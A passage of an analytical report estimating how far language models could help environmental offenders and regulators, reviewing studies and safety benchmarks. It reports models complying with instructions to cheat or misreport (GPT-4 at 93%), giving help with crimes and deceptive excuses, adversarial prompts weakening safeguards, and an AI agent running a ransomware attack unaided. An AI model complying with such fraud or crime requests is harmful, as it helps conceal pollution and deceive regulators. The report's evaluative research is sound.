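If software prepares and submits a company's reports, fewer employees need to know about a fraud. Suppose ten employees know and each has a 10% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it that year is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If software replaces seven of them, the chance rises to 0.9³, or 73%.

The effect is much smaller if employees rarely speak up. If each person has a 1% chance of doing so, replacing the same seven employees raises the chance of silence only from 90% to 97%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that automation matters most in companies where staff would otherwise object. In a company like Southern Water, where staff complained to managers for years without result, automation might change little.

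Volkswagen automated its fraud. Once engineers had written the software, it rigged the tests for each new car, so nobody had to falsify the results. Automation can also make fraud harder. China's monitors send data to the ministry, which leaves fewer opportunities to alter the figures later. Some companies fabricated the data anyway, and Enviliance describes cases in which the authorities caught them. Automation can also preserve evidence. At Southern Water, data from monitoring equipment helped the company identify the deliberately missed samples.

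### An experiment on delegating dishonesty

Employees and AI systems may both refuse to falsify a report. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examined how often people ask machines to cheat and how often the machines comply. The research involved 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

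In the basic game, participants watched ten die rolls and reported the results. They earned one cent for each point reported, so an honest participant would earn 35 cents on average and one who always reported a six would earn 60. The first experiment randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to use one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
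|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could set a goal without spelling out the lie. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, had very similar results.

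Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for a human and for a language model. They found no evidence that people asked for cheating more often when instructing the model. But when the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%, even though the humans could earn a bonus for complying. In a second game, in which participants declared income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, humans complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 61%.

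An explicit ban on misreporting in the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The dial experiment did not use language models, so its result does not depend on their age.

### How far the game applies to companies

Behaviour in the die-roll game predicts some dishonesty outside the laboratory, such as fare dodging. Hiding pollution, however, involves co-workers and much larger sums of money. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their games left out collusion and teamwork.

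Managers can already set a goal and leave their staff to work out how to meet it. At Southern Water, a manager said that the quality of treated water had "always been king", while untreated discharges received little attention. Giving the same goal to software might not make managers more dishonest. The experiment with the dial did not test this, because it did not include people setting such goals for human agents.

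The models' obedience is more relevant to companies. If an employee would refuse to write a false report, a model that will write it removes an obstacle. But employees may refuse more or less often than participants did in the laboratory. Participants who refused gave up only a small bonus, whereas an employee who refuses might lose a job and one who agrees might go to prison. The study is a good reason to test this in more realistic workplaces, but it cannot show how much more pollution companies would hide.

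Companies might also look for a model that will comply. In a supplementary experiment, participants who could choose an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest agents. This preference resembles the Chinese market for guaranteed passes. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which users' choices determine which AI agents become common.

### Where help with compliance becomes help with concealment

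Businesses have good reasons to ask a language model about environmental rules. One of Southern Water's permits ran to 80 pages. The company reviewed its sewage works and found 991 compliance issues at 245 of them. Fifty-eight of the issues concerned its copies of the permits, some of which had missing pages or incorrect details. A model that found such mistakes could help prevent breaches.

Some requests are clearly improper, such as asking a model to invent a measurement, but others are ambiguous. For example, an operator might give a model its permit and a list of last month's incidents, then ask which ones broke a permit condition and which it has to report. An honest operator needs the answer to notify the regulator and repair the equipment, but a dishonest one could use it to decide which incidents to hide.

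Jurkevicius and Hsu built a similar tool for inspectors, which compared 74 incidents at the Dutch coke plants with permit conditions and recommended whether to investigate further. With a basic search method, 58% of its reports cited a condition that applied to the other plant, but an improved version eliminated this error. The improvement would be just as useful to an operator, whatever the operator's intentions.

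Refusing all such requests would mostly affect honest businesses. If 1,000 operators ask and 50 intend to hide something, a refusal denies help to 950 honest ones, while the other 50 may be able to ask a consultant. A later request to remove a reportable spill from a report would be much stronger evidence of intent, and a model could refuse it, but by then the operator would already know which incidents broke the permit.

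## What language models could add, and what offenders are known to use

Most bottlenecks in environmental crime are physical or social. A language model works only with text, images, data and software, so it can help most when the bottleneck is office work.

### Abilities compared with bottlenecks

The table below rates how far a current model could increase each crime above the baseline.

- "None" means no plausible effect.
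- "Low" means that a model could save time or money, but some other step would still limit the crime.
- "Medium" means that it could bring in newcomers or let existing offenders do noticeably more.
- "High" would mean that it removed a main bottleneck for most offenders. No cell earns this rating.

Nobody has measured these effects, so the ratings are judgements based on the cases and surveys described so far.

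| What the crime needs | Illegal dumping | Wildlife trafficking | Illegal logging | Pollution evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and technical information | Low: dumping takes little knowledge | Medium: newcomers to rare plants and insects may lack it | Low: many offenders are experienced | Low: large firms employ experts |
| Translation | Low: useful only for exports | Low: sellers already use translation software | Low: exporters already deal with foreign buyers | None: the firm and its regulator share a language |
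| Drafting and documents | Medium: some landfills and ports check descriptions | Low: an official has to issue the permit | Medium: foreign officials may be unable to check papers | Medium: good explanations can delay an investigation |
| Marketing | Low: cheap adverts already attract customers | Low: a photograph and a few words are enough | Low: sawmills already have buyers | None: there is nothing to sell |
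| Planning | Low: the logistics are simple | Low: contacts matter more than a plan | Low: crews know the area | Low: managers know their own site |
| Data analysis | Low: offenders already face little risk | Low: many sellers advertise openly | Low: weak checks leave little to analyse | Medium: it can show which incidents broke the permit |
| Automated office work | Low: outright dumping needs no records | Low: the supply of animals runs out first | Low: approved timber credits run out first | Medium: fewer employees need to know |
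| Physical labour and equipment | None: needs lorries and drivers | None: people have to catch and carry the goods | None: needs machines and crews | None: the plant and its monitors are on site |
| Access | None: needs a site that takes waste | None: needs the animals or plants | None: needs a forest and a road | None: the firm already has its permit |
| Trust | Low: customers seldom check whom they hire | Low: buyers want proof of past sales | Low: partners often know each other | Low: staff can still report the fraud |
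| Corruption | None: a complicit site has to take the load | None: an official has to accept the risk | None: an official has to approve the harvest | None: a testing firm has to stamp the report |

Only six of the 44 cells reach "medium". Three of them are for pollution evasion, where much of the offence consists of records and explanations. Those three ratings apply mainly to small businesses without specialist staff.

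Many of the low ratings reflect how much help offenders already have. According to Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025), a survey by the EU's police agency, some wildlife networks include specialists in veterinary science, chemistry and biology, and others hire them when needed. Many waste traffickers now run legal waste businesses and know the regulations well. A chatbot would add little to what these groups already know.

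Marketing for illegal dumping gets a low rating because simple advertising methods work. The Joint Unit for Waste Crime stopped one illegal firm from advertising by taking down two websites, warning its customers and removing its signs from local roundabouts.

Legal information can also prevent offences. *AI platforms offer promise in limiting the illegal wildlife trade* (Miller, 2026) describes University of Kent research in which some AI platforms gave would-be buyers more information about legality than a Google search did.

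### How much office work agents can do

The ratings for office work are the most likely to go out of date. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps, using software as a person would) on real freelance projects. It measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other recent models.

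An offender who would once have paid a freelancer to prepare documents or a website may therefore be able to use an agent instead. The agent still fails more often than it succeeds. If a plan needed three such projects, each with an independent 41.3% chance of success, all three would succeed only 7% of the time. Someone who can recognise a bad result and ask for another would do much better. Novices are less able to do that, so they may gain less than the score suggests. But filling in a form is easier than most freelance projects, and an agent may already do it reliably.

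The index includes only work that a person can do remotely, so even a score of 100% would not mean that a model could do physical work such as driving a lorry or putting an animal in a crate.

An automated crime can still fail at one step. *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, describes a July 2026 ransomware attack in which an AI agent moved through a computer network, stole credentials and encrypted files without human direction. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but this victim had no reliable way to pay. Likewise, an agent that could write every document for a timber shipment would earn nothing without timber and a buyer.

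### Will cheaper paperwork bring in newcomers?

One view is that language models make it so easy to handle paperwork, work in foreign languages and communicate at scale that people without criminal connections can enter the trade. Europol argues that generative AI has greatly lowered the barriers to entry for digital crimes, partly because criminals can now write messages in many languages. *Weaponizing Artificial Intelligence* (Velasco, Flores Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about organised crime in general.

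This view is more plausible for environmental crime than it may sound, because many law-abiding people already have the physical means, such as farmers with land and vehicles or sawmill owners with machines. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people in a region have what they need to take in illegal waste, but only 100 of them could produce convincing records. If a language model enabled half of the other 900 to do so, the number of people capable of the crime would rise from 100 to 550, though most of them would presumably stay honest. The model would make no difference if all 1,000 could already produce the records or pay someone who can.

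The opposing view is that offenders can already buy paperwork, and that physical resources and contacts are harder to get. Europol describes waste brokers who help obtain fraudulent documents and connect waste producers with people who will dispose of the waste. In one Europol case, a network brought hazardous waste from Italy, Slovenia and Germany to Croatia and buried or dumped at least 35,000 tonnes of it, making a profit of at least 4 million euros. The network needed suppliers, transport and at least three places to leave the waste.

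Technology may eventually ease some physical limits too. Velasco and colleagues describe an uncrewed cocaine-smuggling vessel that the Colombian navy seized in 2025, but its operators steered it by remote control, so it did not rely on language models.

The two views predict different things, as the next table shows.

| What to observe | If paperwork, language and scale limit the crime | If physical and social inputs limit it |
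|---|---|---|
| Offenders in cases that involve documents | More first-time offenders without brokers or contacts | Mostly established networks and clients of the same brokers |
| Price of false papers | Falls sharply | Holds, because it mainly pays for someone's legal risk |
| Why attempts fail | Fewer fail because of bad documents, and more succeed overall | They still fail for lack of goods, transport or buyers |
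| Crimes that need no papers, such as fly-tipping | Grow more slowly than crimes that need them | Follow much the same trend |

None of these observations would be conclusive on its own. For example, if regulators got better at catching small offenders, more newcomers would appear in court even if no more of them were committing crimes. The price of false papers may be the most informative, since it should fall soon after a cheap substitute appears, but nobody seems to publish such prices regularly.

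The limited evidence mostly favours the physical and social explanation. Launderers in Pará and bird exporters in the Solomon Islands moved very large volumes before ChatGPT existed, so paperwork was not stopping them. However, these cases include only people who got past the paperwork, so they provide little evidence about anyone it kept out.

### What investigators have seen

Some environmental offenders almost certainly use language models. TRM Labs reports that generative AI reached 53% of the US population within three years of ChatGPT's launch, and offenders are unlikely to be an exception. But a parrot seller who asks a chatbot to edit his advert might have sold the bird anyway. A case is good evidence of uplift only if investigators establish which step the model helped with and how the offender would have managed without it.

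GI-TOC makes the boldest claim, stating in its May 2026 report on enforcement that environmental crime networks already use AI to evade detection, for example by generating synthetic documents, adapting online listings and analysing enforcement patterns. The report names no network, country or seizure to support this.

The footnote to that sentence lists three publications about AI and crime in general: *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell and colleagues, 2020), *Artificial intelligence crime* (Blauth, Gstrein and Zwitter, 2022) and TRM Labs' *The rise of AI-enabled crime* (January 2025). None has environmental crime in its title, and the oldest appeared two years before ChatGPT. The next footnote supports a recommendation to design enforcement tools with criminal use of AI in mind. It cites a 2025 news item from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, on how poorly equipped UK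 police are for AI-enabled crime.

People at GI-TOC's workshop in Bangkok may know of cases they cannot publish, but the report does not attribute the claim to them. For now the claim is an assertion, although some of the tactics it lists are more plausible than others.

Language models could most plausibly help environmental offenders by generating fake documents. TRM Labs has found services that sell AI-generated identity papers and professional letters to people who want to open cryptocurrency accounts under false names. Customs officers checking foreign timber papers face a similar problem to exchanges checking strangers' passports online, so the technique could spread to timber trafficking, though TRM Labs does not report that it has.

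Language models could plausibly also help wildlife traffickers reword listings to evade platform bans, and might produce new wording faster, but this doesn't require AI. *How Wildlife Traffickers Are Using Coded Language to Sell Protected Animals* (Postma, 2026) identified nine Facebook groups, with more than 70,000 members in total, where coded language had helped dealers evade the platform's bans for years.

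Analysing enforcement patterns is harder to believe as a common practice. It takes effort, and many offenders already face little enforcement.

Europol is more cautious than GI-TOC. Its assessment, which draws on thousands of investigations, describes AI as already important in fraud, cyber attacks and the production of child abuse images. Europol also expects AI to make illegal firearms and counterfeit goods easier to produce. Its pages on environmental crime discuss websites, online marketplaces and social media but do not mention AI. In its conclusions, Europol describes relevant uses of AI as "on the horizon" for a group of physical trafficking crimes that includes waste trafficking.

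Both organisations could be right, because GI-TOC wrote more than a year after Europol and the situation may have changed in between. But the newest of the three publications in GI-TOC's footnote dates from January 2025, so these publications cannot be evidence of a change since Europol's assessment.

Other accounts add little. Velasco and colleagues have headings for AI-assisted cyber crime, fraud, drones and disinformation, among others, but none for environmental crime. In United for Wildlife's *Outsmarting the traffickers* (2026), the head of the charity's parent foundation warns that "criminals are advancing too". The article's examples of what traffickers do are paying in cryptocurrency, using coded language and using several accounts.

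The drug trade is a useful comparison because it also depends on smuggling physical goods. TRM Labs scores AI adoption in four kinds of cryptocurrency-related crime by how common AI use is, how many stages of the crime involve it and how advanced it is. The overall score rose from 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. Scams were the most advanced category and drug trafficking the least.

Drug sellers use AI mainly for product pictures, logos and adverts. TRM Labs found no evidence of its use in making drugs, laundering money or cashing out. Using AI can also make buyers trust sellers less. Buyers warn each other about markets that look AI-generated, and some complained that one seller's AI-generated photographs did not match the drugs they received.

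TRM Labs sells software for investigating these crimes, and its scores rely partly on expert judgement, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But a company selling such software has no obvious reason to play down AI-enabled crime, which makes its low rating for drugs more credible.

The comparison with the drug trade may still understate how much language models could help environmental criminals. People who launder timber or waste depend on documents such as export permits, which heroin dealers do not need. Wildlife sales to buyers who do not ask for papers are more like the drug trade.

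The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that offenders make little use of language models. To detect such use, investigators would usually have to find the conversations on a seized phone or obtain them from an AI company, and a prosecutor who already has the smuggled animals in evidence has little reason to look for them.

### What regulators and platforms gain

AI also helps the people who try to stop these crimes, and an estimate of uplift should account for this. Most of the systems they use for images and sensor data are not language models, but they affect the same offenders.

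Brazil's federal police have run the Brasil MAIS programme since 2020. It uses AI to detect deforestation and mining in satellite images, sends tens of thousands of alerts a month and connects about 130,000 users at nearly 730 institutions. GI-TOC reports that deforestation fell between the programme's start and April 2025, and that the programme yielded billions of dollars in fines, seized goods and frozen assets.

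The footnote for these results refers back to a Mongabay article from April 2023, which cannot cover the following two years. GI-TOC may have meant an April 2025 article by the satellite company Planet Labs, which it cites elsewhere. Even if the results are correct, they do not show how much AI contributed. Deforestation also depends on government policy and beef and timber prices, and offenders do not always pay their fines.

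The Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online, a group of 41 companies, reports blocking 63.3 million prohibited listings and suspected sellers from 2018 to the end of 2025, according to Grange in *How AI is helping keep endangered species offline and in the wild*. The total reported in 2024 was 24.1 million. Grange credits much of this to new AI detection at companies such as Alibaba and Meta.

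The companies counted these removals themselves. One seller can post many listings and may return after a ban, so the number of sales prevented is probably much smaller. Grange notes that many of the companies did not yet collect such data when the coalition began, so later totals may be more complete than earlier ones. The total also does not measure the share of illegal listings that the platforms catch. United for Wildlife points out that the jump partly reflects how many listings the platforms had missed before.

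Grange also describes a tool, built by the Chinese technology company Baidu and the charity IFAW, that recognises 34 species and their products with an average accuracy of 86%. It screened 430,000 suspicious images, correctly identified the targeted wildlife products in 40,000 of them and helped to remove 15,000 posts. Authorities have seized about 4,000 species in recent years, so a tool for 34 of them will miss much of the trade in obscure plants and insects.

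Better targeting may matter more at borders, where officers physically inspect fewer than one in ten international cargo shipments, according to The Week's *New technologies are stepping up the global fight against wildlife trafficking* (2026). The tools described by Fortune (2026) search shipping documents and permits for signs that fluent writing would not hide: species not usually traded along a particular route, oddly heavy or cheap shipments, and complicated journeys through several countries.

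Language models can also read permits for inspectors. Jurkevicius and Hsu found that their screening system for two Dutch coke plants worked about as well with a small model, GPT-5-mini, as with the larger GPT-5.1, so an agency might be able to run such a system cheaply. They found no public record of which incidents inspectors thought worth investigating, so they could not test whether the system's recommendations matched expert judgement. They intend the system for screening, not for deciding whether a company broke the law.

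The benchmark by Yang and colleagues suggests why that limit is sensible. Its 2,521 test items are based on real enforcement cases involving air, water and solid waste pollution. Models did well on tasks with clear facts and fixed rules but were unreliable at building a chain of evidence, combining sources and judging whether officials had followed the correct procedure.

That pattern may favour offenders. Filling in a form follows fixed rules, whereas proving the form false requires evidence from several sources. Medium-sized models also came close to the leading ones on structured tasks, so an offender may not need the best model. However, the benchmark did not test offenders' tasks, and inspectors can check a model's work.

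Language models can also save police time on paperwork. The Czech police have an AI assistant that drafts case descriptions and requests to banks and prosecutors. GI-TOC reports that it shortened case processing by about 40% to 70%, mainly in cyber crime. Environmental cases could benefit too, especially when they involve many companies and bank accounts.

England's Environment Agency plans to use AI against waste crime, according to Envirotec's *Environment Agency to deploy AI to target waste crime and non-compliance* (2026). The agency has plenty of data on businesses with permits. In 2024, it classed 295 permits as persistent poor performers, 150 of them in the waste sector. Operators who never applied for a permit leave fewer records, so the agency has to look for them in other ways. It now has a 33-strong drone squad, according to the Rural Services Network's *Environment Agency Expands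 Use Of Technology To Tackle Waste Crime* (2026), and some of the drones will carry laser scanners that can map waste sites in detail.

### Why detection need not lead to enforcement

A monitoring system run by the charity Wildlife Protection Solutions processes about 40,000 images a day from cameras in protected areas. GI-TOC credits it with contributing to more than 1,000 detections and "several arrests". The gap between detections and arrests shows how much has to happen after a camera spots someone, although some detections may have succeeded without an arrest by letting rangers scare poachers away before they killed anything.

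Inspectors' time often limits how many offences an agency can find. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 alerts a month, 30% of which concern real offences, and can visit 100 sites. If inspectors choose at random, they will find about 30 offences. Doubling the number of alerts would not change that. Ranking the alerts well enough to double the success rate would raise the number to 60, but would still leave more than 2,900 offences unvisited. GI-TOC also warns that too many alerts can overwhelm analysts.

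Some alerts contain too little information to act on. ACAMS Today reports that many online wildlife adverts lack the detail needed to confirm the species, the seller's legitimacy or whether the sale is legal. Transactions are also hard to follow after the first post. If language models make fraudulent adverts easier to produce, investigators may waste more time on adverts for animals that do not exist.

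GI-TOC expects that courts in many countries will not accept AI output as evidence in the near term, so officers will have to collect other evidence to support a lead. They also need legal powers and money. In March 2026, BusinessGreen reported that a committee of British MPs had found the Environment Agency short of both for dealing with illegal dumping and sewage spills. The agency took years to restrict access to Hoad's Wood after the first reports, so detection was not the problem there.

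Corruption can make good technology ineffective. An official who takes bribes to approve false permits can also ignore an alert. A satellite image may still help his superiors or a journalist expose him, as images of Fazenda Odila helped expose the timber trade there.

### The net effect

When detection is rare, even a large improvement in detection may not cancel out a small increase in crime. Suppose smugglers send 1,000 illegal shipments a year and customs officers seize 5% of them, so 950 get through. If language models increase the number of shipments by 10%, to 1,100, and AI screening doubles the seizure rate to 10%, 990 get through. Officers would need to seize nearly 14% to bring the number back to 950.

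Deterrence could reverse that result. If smugglers responded to the higher seizure rate by sending 5% fewer shipments, they would send 1,045, and about 940 would get through. These numbers are also invented, but they show that the net effect depends heavily on how offenders respond to a higher risk.

The balance between offenders and regulators probably also differs between the crimes. For large-scale dumping in England, AI may change little on either side, because offenders need land and lorries and the agency often knows where they are. Satellite monitoring gives regulators an advantage against loggers who clear whole areas, but less of one against those who take a few valuable trees. Polluters and regulators could both gain a good deal from language models, and regulators who take their own measurements have the better prospects.

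GI-TOC warns that AI monitoring tends to expose small, visible offenders while financiers and organised networks stay hidden. The newcomers whom a language model might help are mostly small and visible, so better monitoring could catch many of them. Sellers of little-known plants and insects are a likely exception, because tools built to detect ivory or tiger skins will not recognise what they sell. These sellers also have the most to gain from the information a model provides.

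## What existing tests of language models show

At least four studies published between November 2025 and October 2026 tested how language models respond to requests related to environmental harm or to crime in general. In one study, most models gave harmful answers to 5% of requests or fewer, while in another, most gave unsafe answers to more than a quarter. These results are not directly comparable because the studies used very different requests and scoring rules. None of the studies tested what an offender could do with the answers.

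### Questions about protected wildlife

In a 2026 study in *Conservation Biology*, David Roberts and Jason Nurse of the University of Kent examined how AI platforms' safeguards handle requests related to the illegal wildlife trade. According to Miller, the platforms did better overall than an ordinary Google search at preventing potentially illegal trade. Gemini did best, closely followed by DeepSeek, Grok and ChatGPT.

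The safeguards were strongest for slow lorises, chimpanzees and tigers, and weakest for corals, tarantulas and orchids. Limiting uplift would require nearly the opposite pattern, because a lack of information is more likely to hold back newcomers to the trade in little-known species than established tiger traffickers. Roberts suggested that the pattern may reflect public interest in certain animals, because models learn from text on the internet. If so, safeguards will tend to be strongest for well-known animals, whatever their risk of extinction.

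This study comes closest of the four to testing against a baseline because it includes a comparison with Google. A chatbot that makes illegal sellers harder to find than a search engine does provides no uplift to a buyer who uses it instead of the search engine, but a buyer can use both. Nurse said that some answers contained links to websites that might be trading illegally. A chatbot could also translate a message to a seller. Miller ranks the platforms but doesn't give their scores, so it is unclear how large their advantage over Google is.

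Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Large Language Models*, also asked language models about protected species. They wrote 13 everyday questions about animals and 13 about plants, and applied them to 227 animal species and 58 plant species that have China's highest level of protection. Some questions named the species, and others included a photograph instead.

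Models often gave a warning or a safer alternative when asked about buying or hunting an animal, or selling or shipping a plant. They seldom did so when asked about feeding, watering or propagation. They also did worse with photographs, partly because they often failed to recognise the species. Recognition rates varied with the question and peaked at almost 40% for animals and just over 20% for plants. Even when a model recognised a protected species, it rarely gave an explicit conservation warning. Luo and colleagues conclude that most warnings depended on the type of question rather than the species.

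When a model fails to identify a rare plant, a buyer gets no warning about it, and a novice poacher doesn't learn from the model that the plant is valuable. This test included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, so both effects may already be smaller.

### Openly harmful requests

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on a benchmark, or standard set of questions, that covers many kinds of risk, including seven environmental categories. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was harmful.

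On direct requests, 20 of the 22 models gave harmful answers at most 5% of the time, averaged across the seven categories, and six of those gave none. The other two were Grok-4-Fast, at 10%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, at 11%. Adversarial prompts, written to get around a model's safeguards, raised some models' rates considerably.

| Category | Examples of what it covers | Models with at least one harmful answer, out of 22 | Highest rate for any model |
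|---|---|---|---|
| Resource overexploitation | Overuse of forests, wildlife, fisheries and minerals | 12 | 50% |
| Habitat encroachment | Construction at the expense of ecosystems | 7 | 15% |
| Biodiversity | Taking too many wild plants or animals | 6 | 15% |
| Recycling misconduct | Cheating in waste sorting, pollution disguised as reuse | 6 | 10% |
| Direct pollution | Dumping wastewater, toxic emissions, open burning | 4 | 15% |
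| Environmental decisions | Short-sighted advice on policy or restoration | 3 | 10% |
| AI's own footprint | Energy, water and electronic waste | 2 | 10% |

More models failed in resource overexploitation, the category closest to illegal logging, than in any other. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 optimised for long reasoning, gave harmful answers to half of the requests in this category, while the standard version gave no harmful answers in any category.

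Every rate for a single category is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each category contains only 20 requests. The 50% result would then mean 10 harmful answers out of 20, and the true rate for similar requests could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Low scores are also uncertain, because a model that gave harmful answers to 14% of such requests would have about a one in 20 chance of giving none in 20.

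Tong and colleagues suggest that training for better reasoning can weaken a model's safeguards, but their evidence is thin because it comes from comparing two versions of one model. In a larger study, *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that two reasoning models were less safe than their ordinary counterparts, but that Gemini 2.5 Flash was safer with reasoning turned on.

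Three of the seven categories, habitat encroachment, environmental decisions and AI's own footprint, have little to do with crime and mainly concern bad advice to people who may be acting lawfully. None of the seven descriptions covers permits, customs papers or finding buyers, steps where a language model could plausibly help an offender.

### Requests modelled on real crimes

Offenders are unlikely to phrase their questions the way a safety researcher would. Wang and colleagues tried to make requests more realistic by starting from Chinese and American court judgments. A language model rewrote the facts of each case as a first-person account, usually of a crime the user was planning. Legal experts listed 25 aims for each country, such as preparing tools, assessing the risk or inventing an excuse afterwards. The model then wrote a question that combined a case with one of these aims.

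The resulting benchmark, EVIL, contains 5,747 requests covering 269 types of offence. Human reviewers checked 300 requests from each country and confirmed that 91% of the Chinese requests and 98% of the American ones were for something unlawful. GPT-4o judged the models' answers and counted an answer as unsafe if it gave any help with the crime or with an excuse for it.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models, two of them both with and without reasoning, giving 12 results per country. Fewer than 75% of answers were safe in nine of the 12 results for China and 11 of the 12 for the United States. GPT-4o gave safe answers 57% of the time for both countries. Magistral, a fairly small reasoning model, scored lowest, with 15% for China and 25% for the United States.

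Llama 3.1 had the highest rates of safe answers, 83% and 85%, mostly because it refused in a few words. It warned users of the consequences and suggested a lawful alternative in only about 1% of cases. EVIL contains almost no lawful requests, so it cannot show whether Llama would as readily refuse honest users, such as a factory operator who wants to know which incidents to report.

Models did worse on crimes against societal interests than on crimes against individuals or property. Wang and colleagues define societal interests to include public order, public safety and environmental protection. The gap was modest. In the Chinese tests, GPT-4o's share of safe answers was probably 3 to 15 percentage points lower for societal crimes than for crimes against individuals. In the American tests, the difference for GPT-4o was small enough to be due to chance.

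EVIL very probably includes some environmental offences, because the Chinese judgments cover every type of criminal case and China's criminal code punishes pollution and illegal logging. But Wang and colleagues' examples of societal crimes are dangerous driving, gambling, drug possession and money laundering. The result for societal crimes as a whole may mostly reflect offences like these, and the result for environmental crime alone could be better or worse.

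Other patterns in the results are at least consistent with weak safeguards for environmental crime. Most environmental crime is non-violent, and much of it leads to light penalties or involves smuggling. Models gave more help with non-violent crimes than with violent ones. In the Chinese cases, they also gave more help with offences that led to shorter sentences. For smuggling, the average share of safe answers was below 60% in both countries.

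Models were also more likely to help with deceptive excuses than with carrying out a crime. For o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the difference in the American tests was between 14 and 21 percentage points. This is relevant to pollution evasion because a company may want a good excuse for a suspicious measurement. But the excuses in EVIL come from criminal law, such as self-defence or ignorance of the law. Writing one is much easier than writing a technical explanation that will satisfy an engineer at a regulator.

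### Harm that the user has not noticed

Some people break environmental law without realising it. Luo and colleagues' 26 species questions are part of Butterfly, a dataset of 1,094 questions that sound innocent but carry an environmental risk. For the other 1,068, the researchers identified 70 harmful activities in 36 Chinese environmental laws and had a GPT model write everyday questions that might lead to them, which reviewers then checked. One question is about promoting a beach fireworks show, where the hidden risks include debris and injured wildlife.

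Luo and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it suggested a safe alternative or warned about the specific harm. When the five models answered in English at full length, their success rates ranged from 58% (Qwen) to 85% (GPT-5). Asking for a short answer cut these rates to between 30% and 71%. Many short answers went along with the harmful activity and gave no warning, including 48% of Gemini's, compared with 17% of its full answers. A general instruction to mention environmental and legal risks raised the short-answer success rates by 15 to 40 percentage points.

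An answer could count as a success even if it helped with the harmful activity. GPT-5 went along with that activity in 48% of its full answers but usually added a specific warning. Such an answer may be enough to prevent an offence by a user who does not know the law, but the warning will not deter someone who already intends to break it and can still use the help.

GPT-5's lead may also be slightly inflated, because a GPT model wrote the questions and GPT-5 judged the answers, including its own. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of its judgements in a sample of 200, so any bias is probably too small to explain a lead of 16 percentage points.

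### Why the scores differ so much

Gemini 2.5 Flash took part in all three of the benchmark studies, so its results can show how much depends on the test.

| Study | What the user asks | What counts against the model | Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Openly harmful environmental requests | A harmful answer | 4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Requests modelled on court cases of all kinds | Any help with the crime or an excuse for it | 32–42% |
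| Luo and colleagues | Ordinary questions with a hidden environmental risk | Going along with the harmful activity, even with a warning | 62% |

Model quality cannot explain a rise from 4% to 62%. The choice of judge also cannot explain the difference between the first two rows, because GPT-4o judged both. GPT-4o's own results differ in the same way, with harmful answers to 1% of Tong and colleagues' direct requests but unsafe answers to 43% of the requests in EVIL.

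The wording of the requests probably explains much of the difference, since most models detect environmental harm more reliably when the user names it. Luo and colleagues tested this by replacing their innocent questions with ones that openly stated the harmful activity. Qwen gave a specific warning in 90% of its full answers to the new questions, compared with a warning or a safe alternative in only 58% of its answers to the innocent ones. GPT-5 did about equally well with both.

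An even easier kind of test requires a model to identify illegal conduct rather than respond to a request for help. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 scored over 90% on the illegal-activity questions in SafetyBench, an earlier benchmark of this kind. A model can evidently identify conduct as illegal and still help with it.

Results also depend on the scoring rules. EVIL counts an answer as unsafe if it offers any help, even after a serious warning. In one published example, DeepSeek-R1 warned a user about the dangers of practising medicine without a licence but then described how to look like a doctor. Under Luo and colleagues' main measure, a harmful answer with a sufficiently specific warning would have counted as a success.

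Errors by the judging model distort low rates of unsafe answers more than high ones. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's safety judgements matched those of human experts 97% of the time in the Chinese tests and 99% in the American ones. An error rate of 3% makes little difference when a model gives unsafe answers 43% of the time, but a great deal when the reported rate is 1%, as many in *ForesightSafety Bench* are. Six models there received perfect scores, so GPT-4o cannot often have mistaken harmless answers for harmful ones, but it could have missed some harmful answers. The small differences among the 20 best models are therefore not a sound basis for ranking them.

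Rankings also change from one study to another. Gemini came first in the Kent study, but GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on Butterfly. DeepSeek came second in the Kent study, but one version came last on direct requests in *ForesightSafety Bench*. Anyone claiming that one company's models are the safest on environmental crime would need to name the version and the task.

### Where environmental crime falls in lists of harms

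Developers and researchers usually choose what to test from a list of harms, and environmental crime is easy to leave out. Tong and colleagues write that existing benchmarks mostly treat the environment as background to other dangers, particularly chemical and biological ones. The two OpenAI safety policies discussed earlier also leave out environmental crime.

Tong and colleagues list the environment and illegal use as separate categories. The first covers damage such as pollution and overuse of forests. The second covers financial crime, hacking, violent and organised crime, weapons and terrorism. A request for false timber papers might fit neither, because it doesn't describe damage to a forest or any of the listed crimes.

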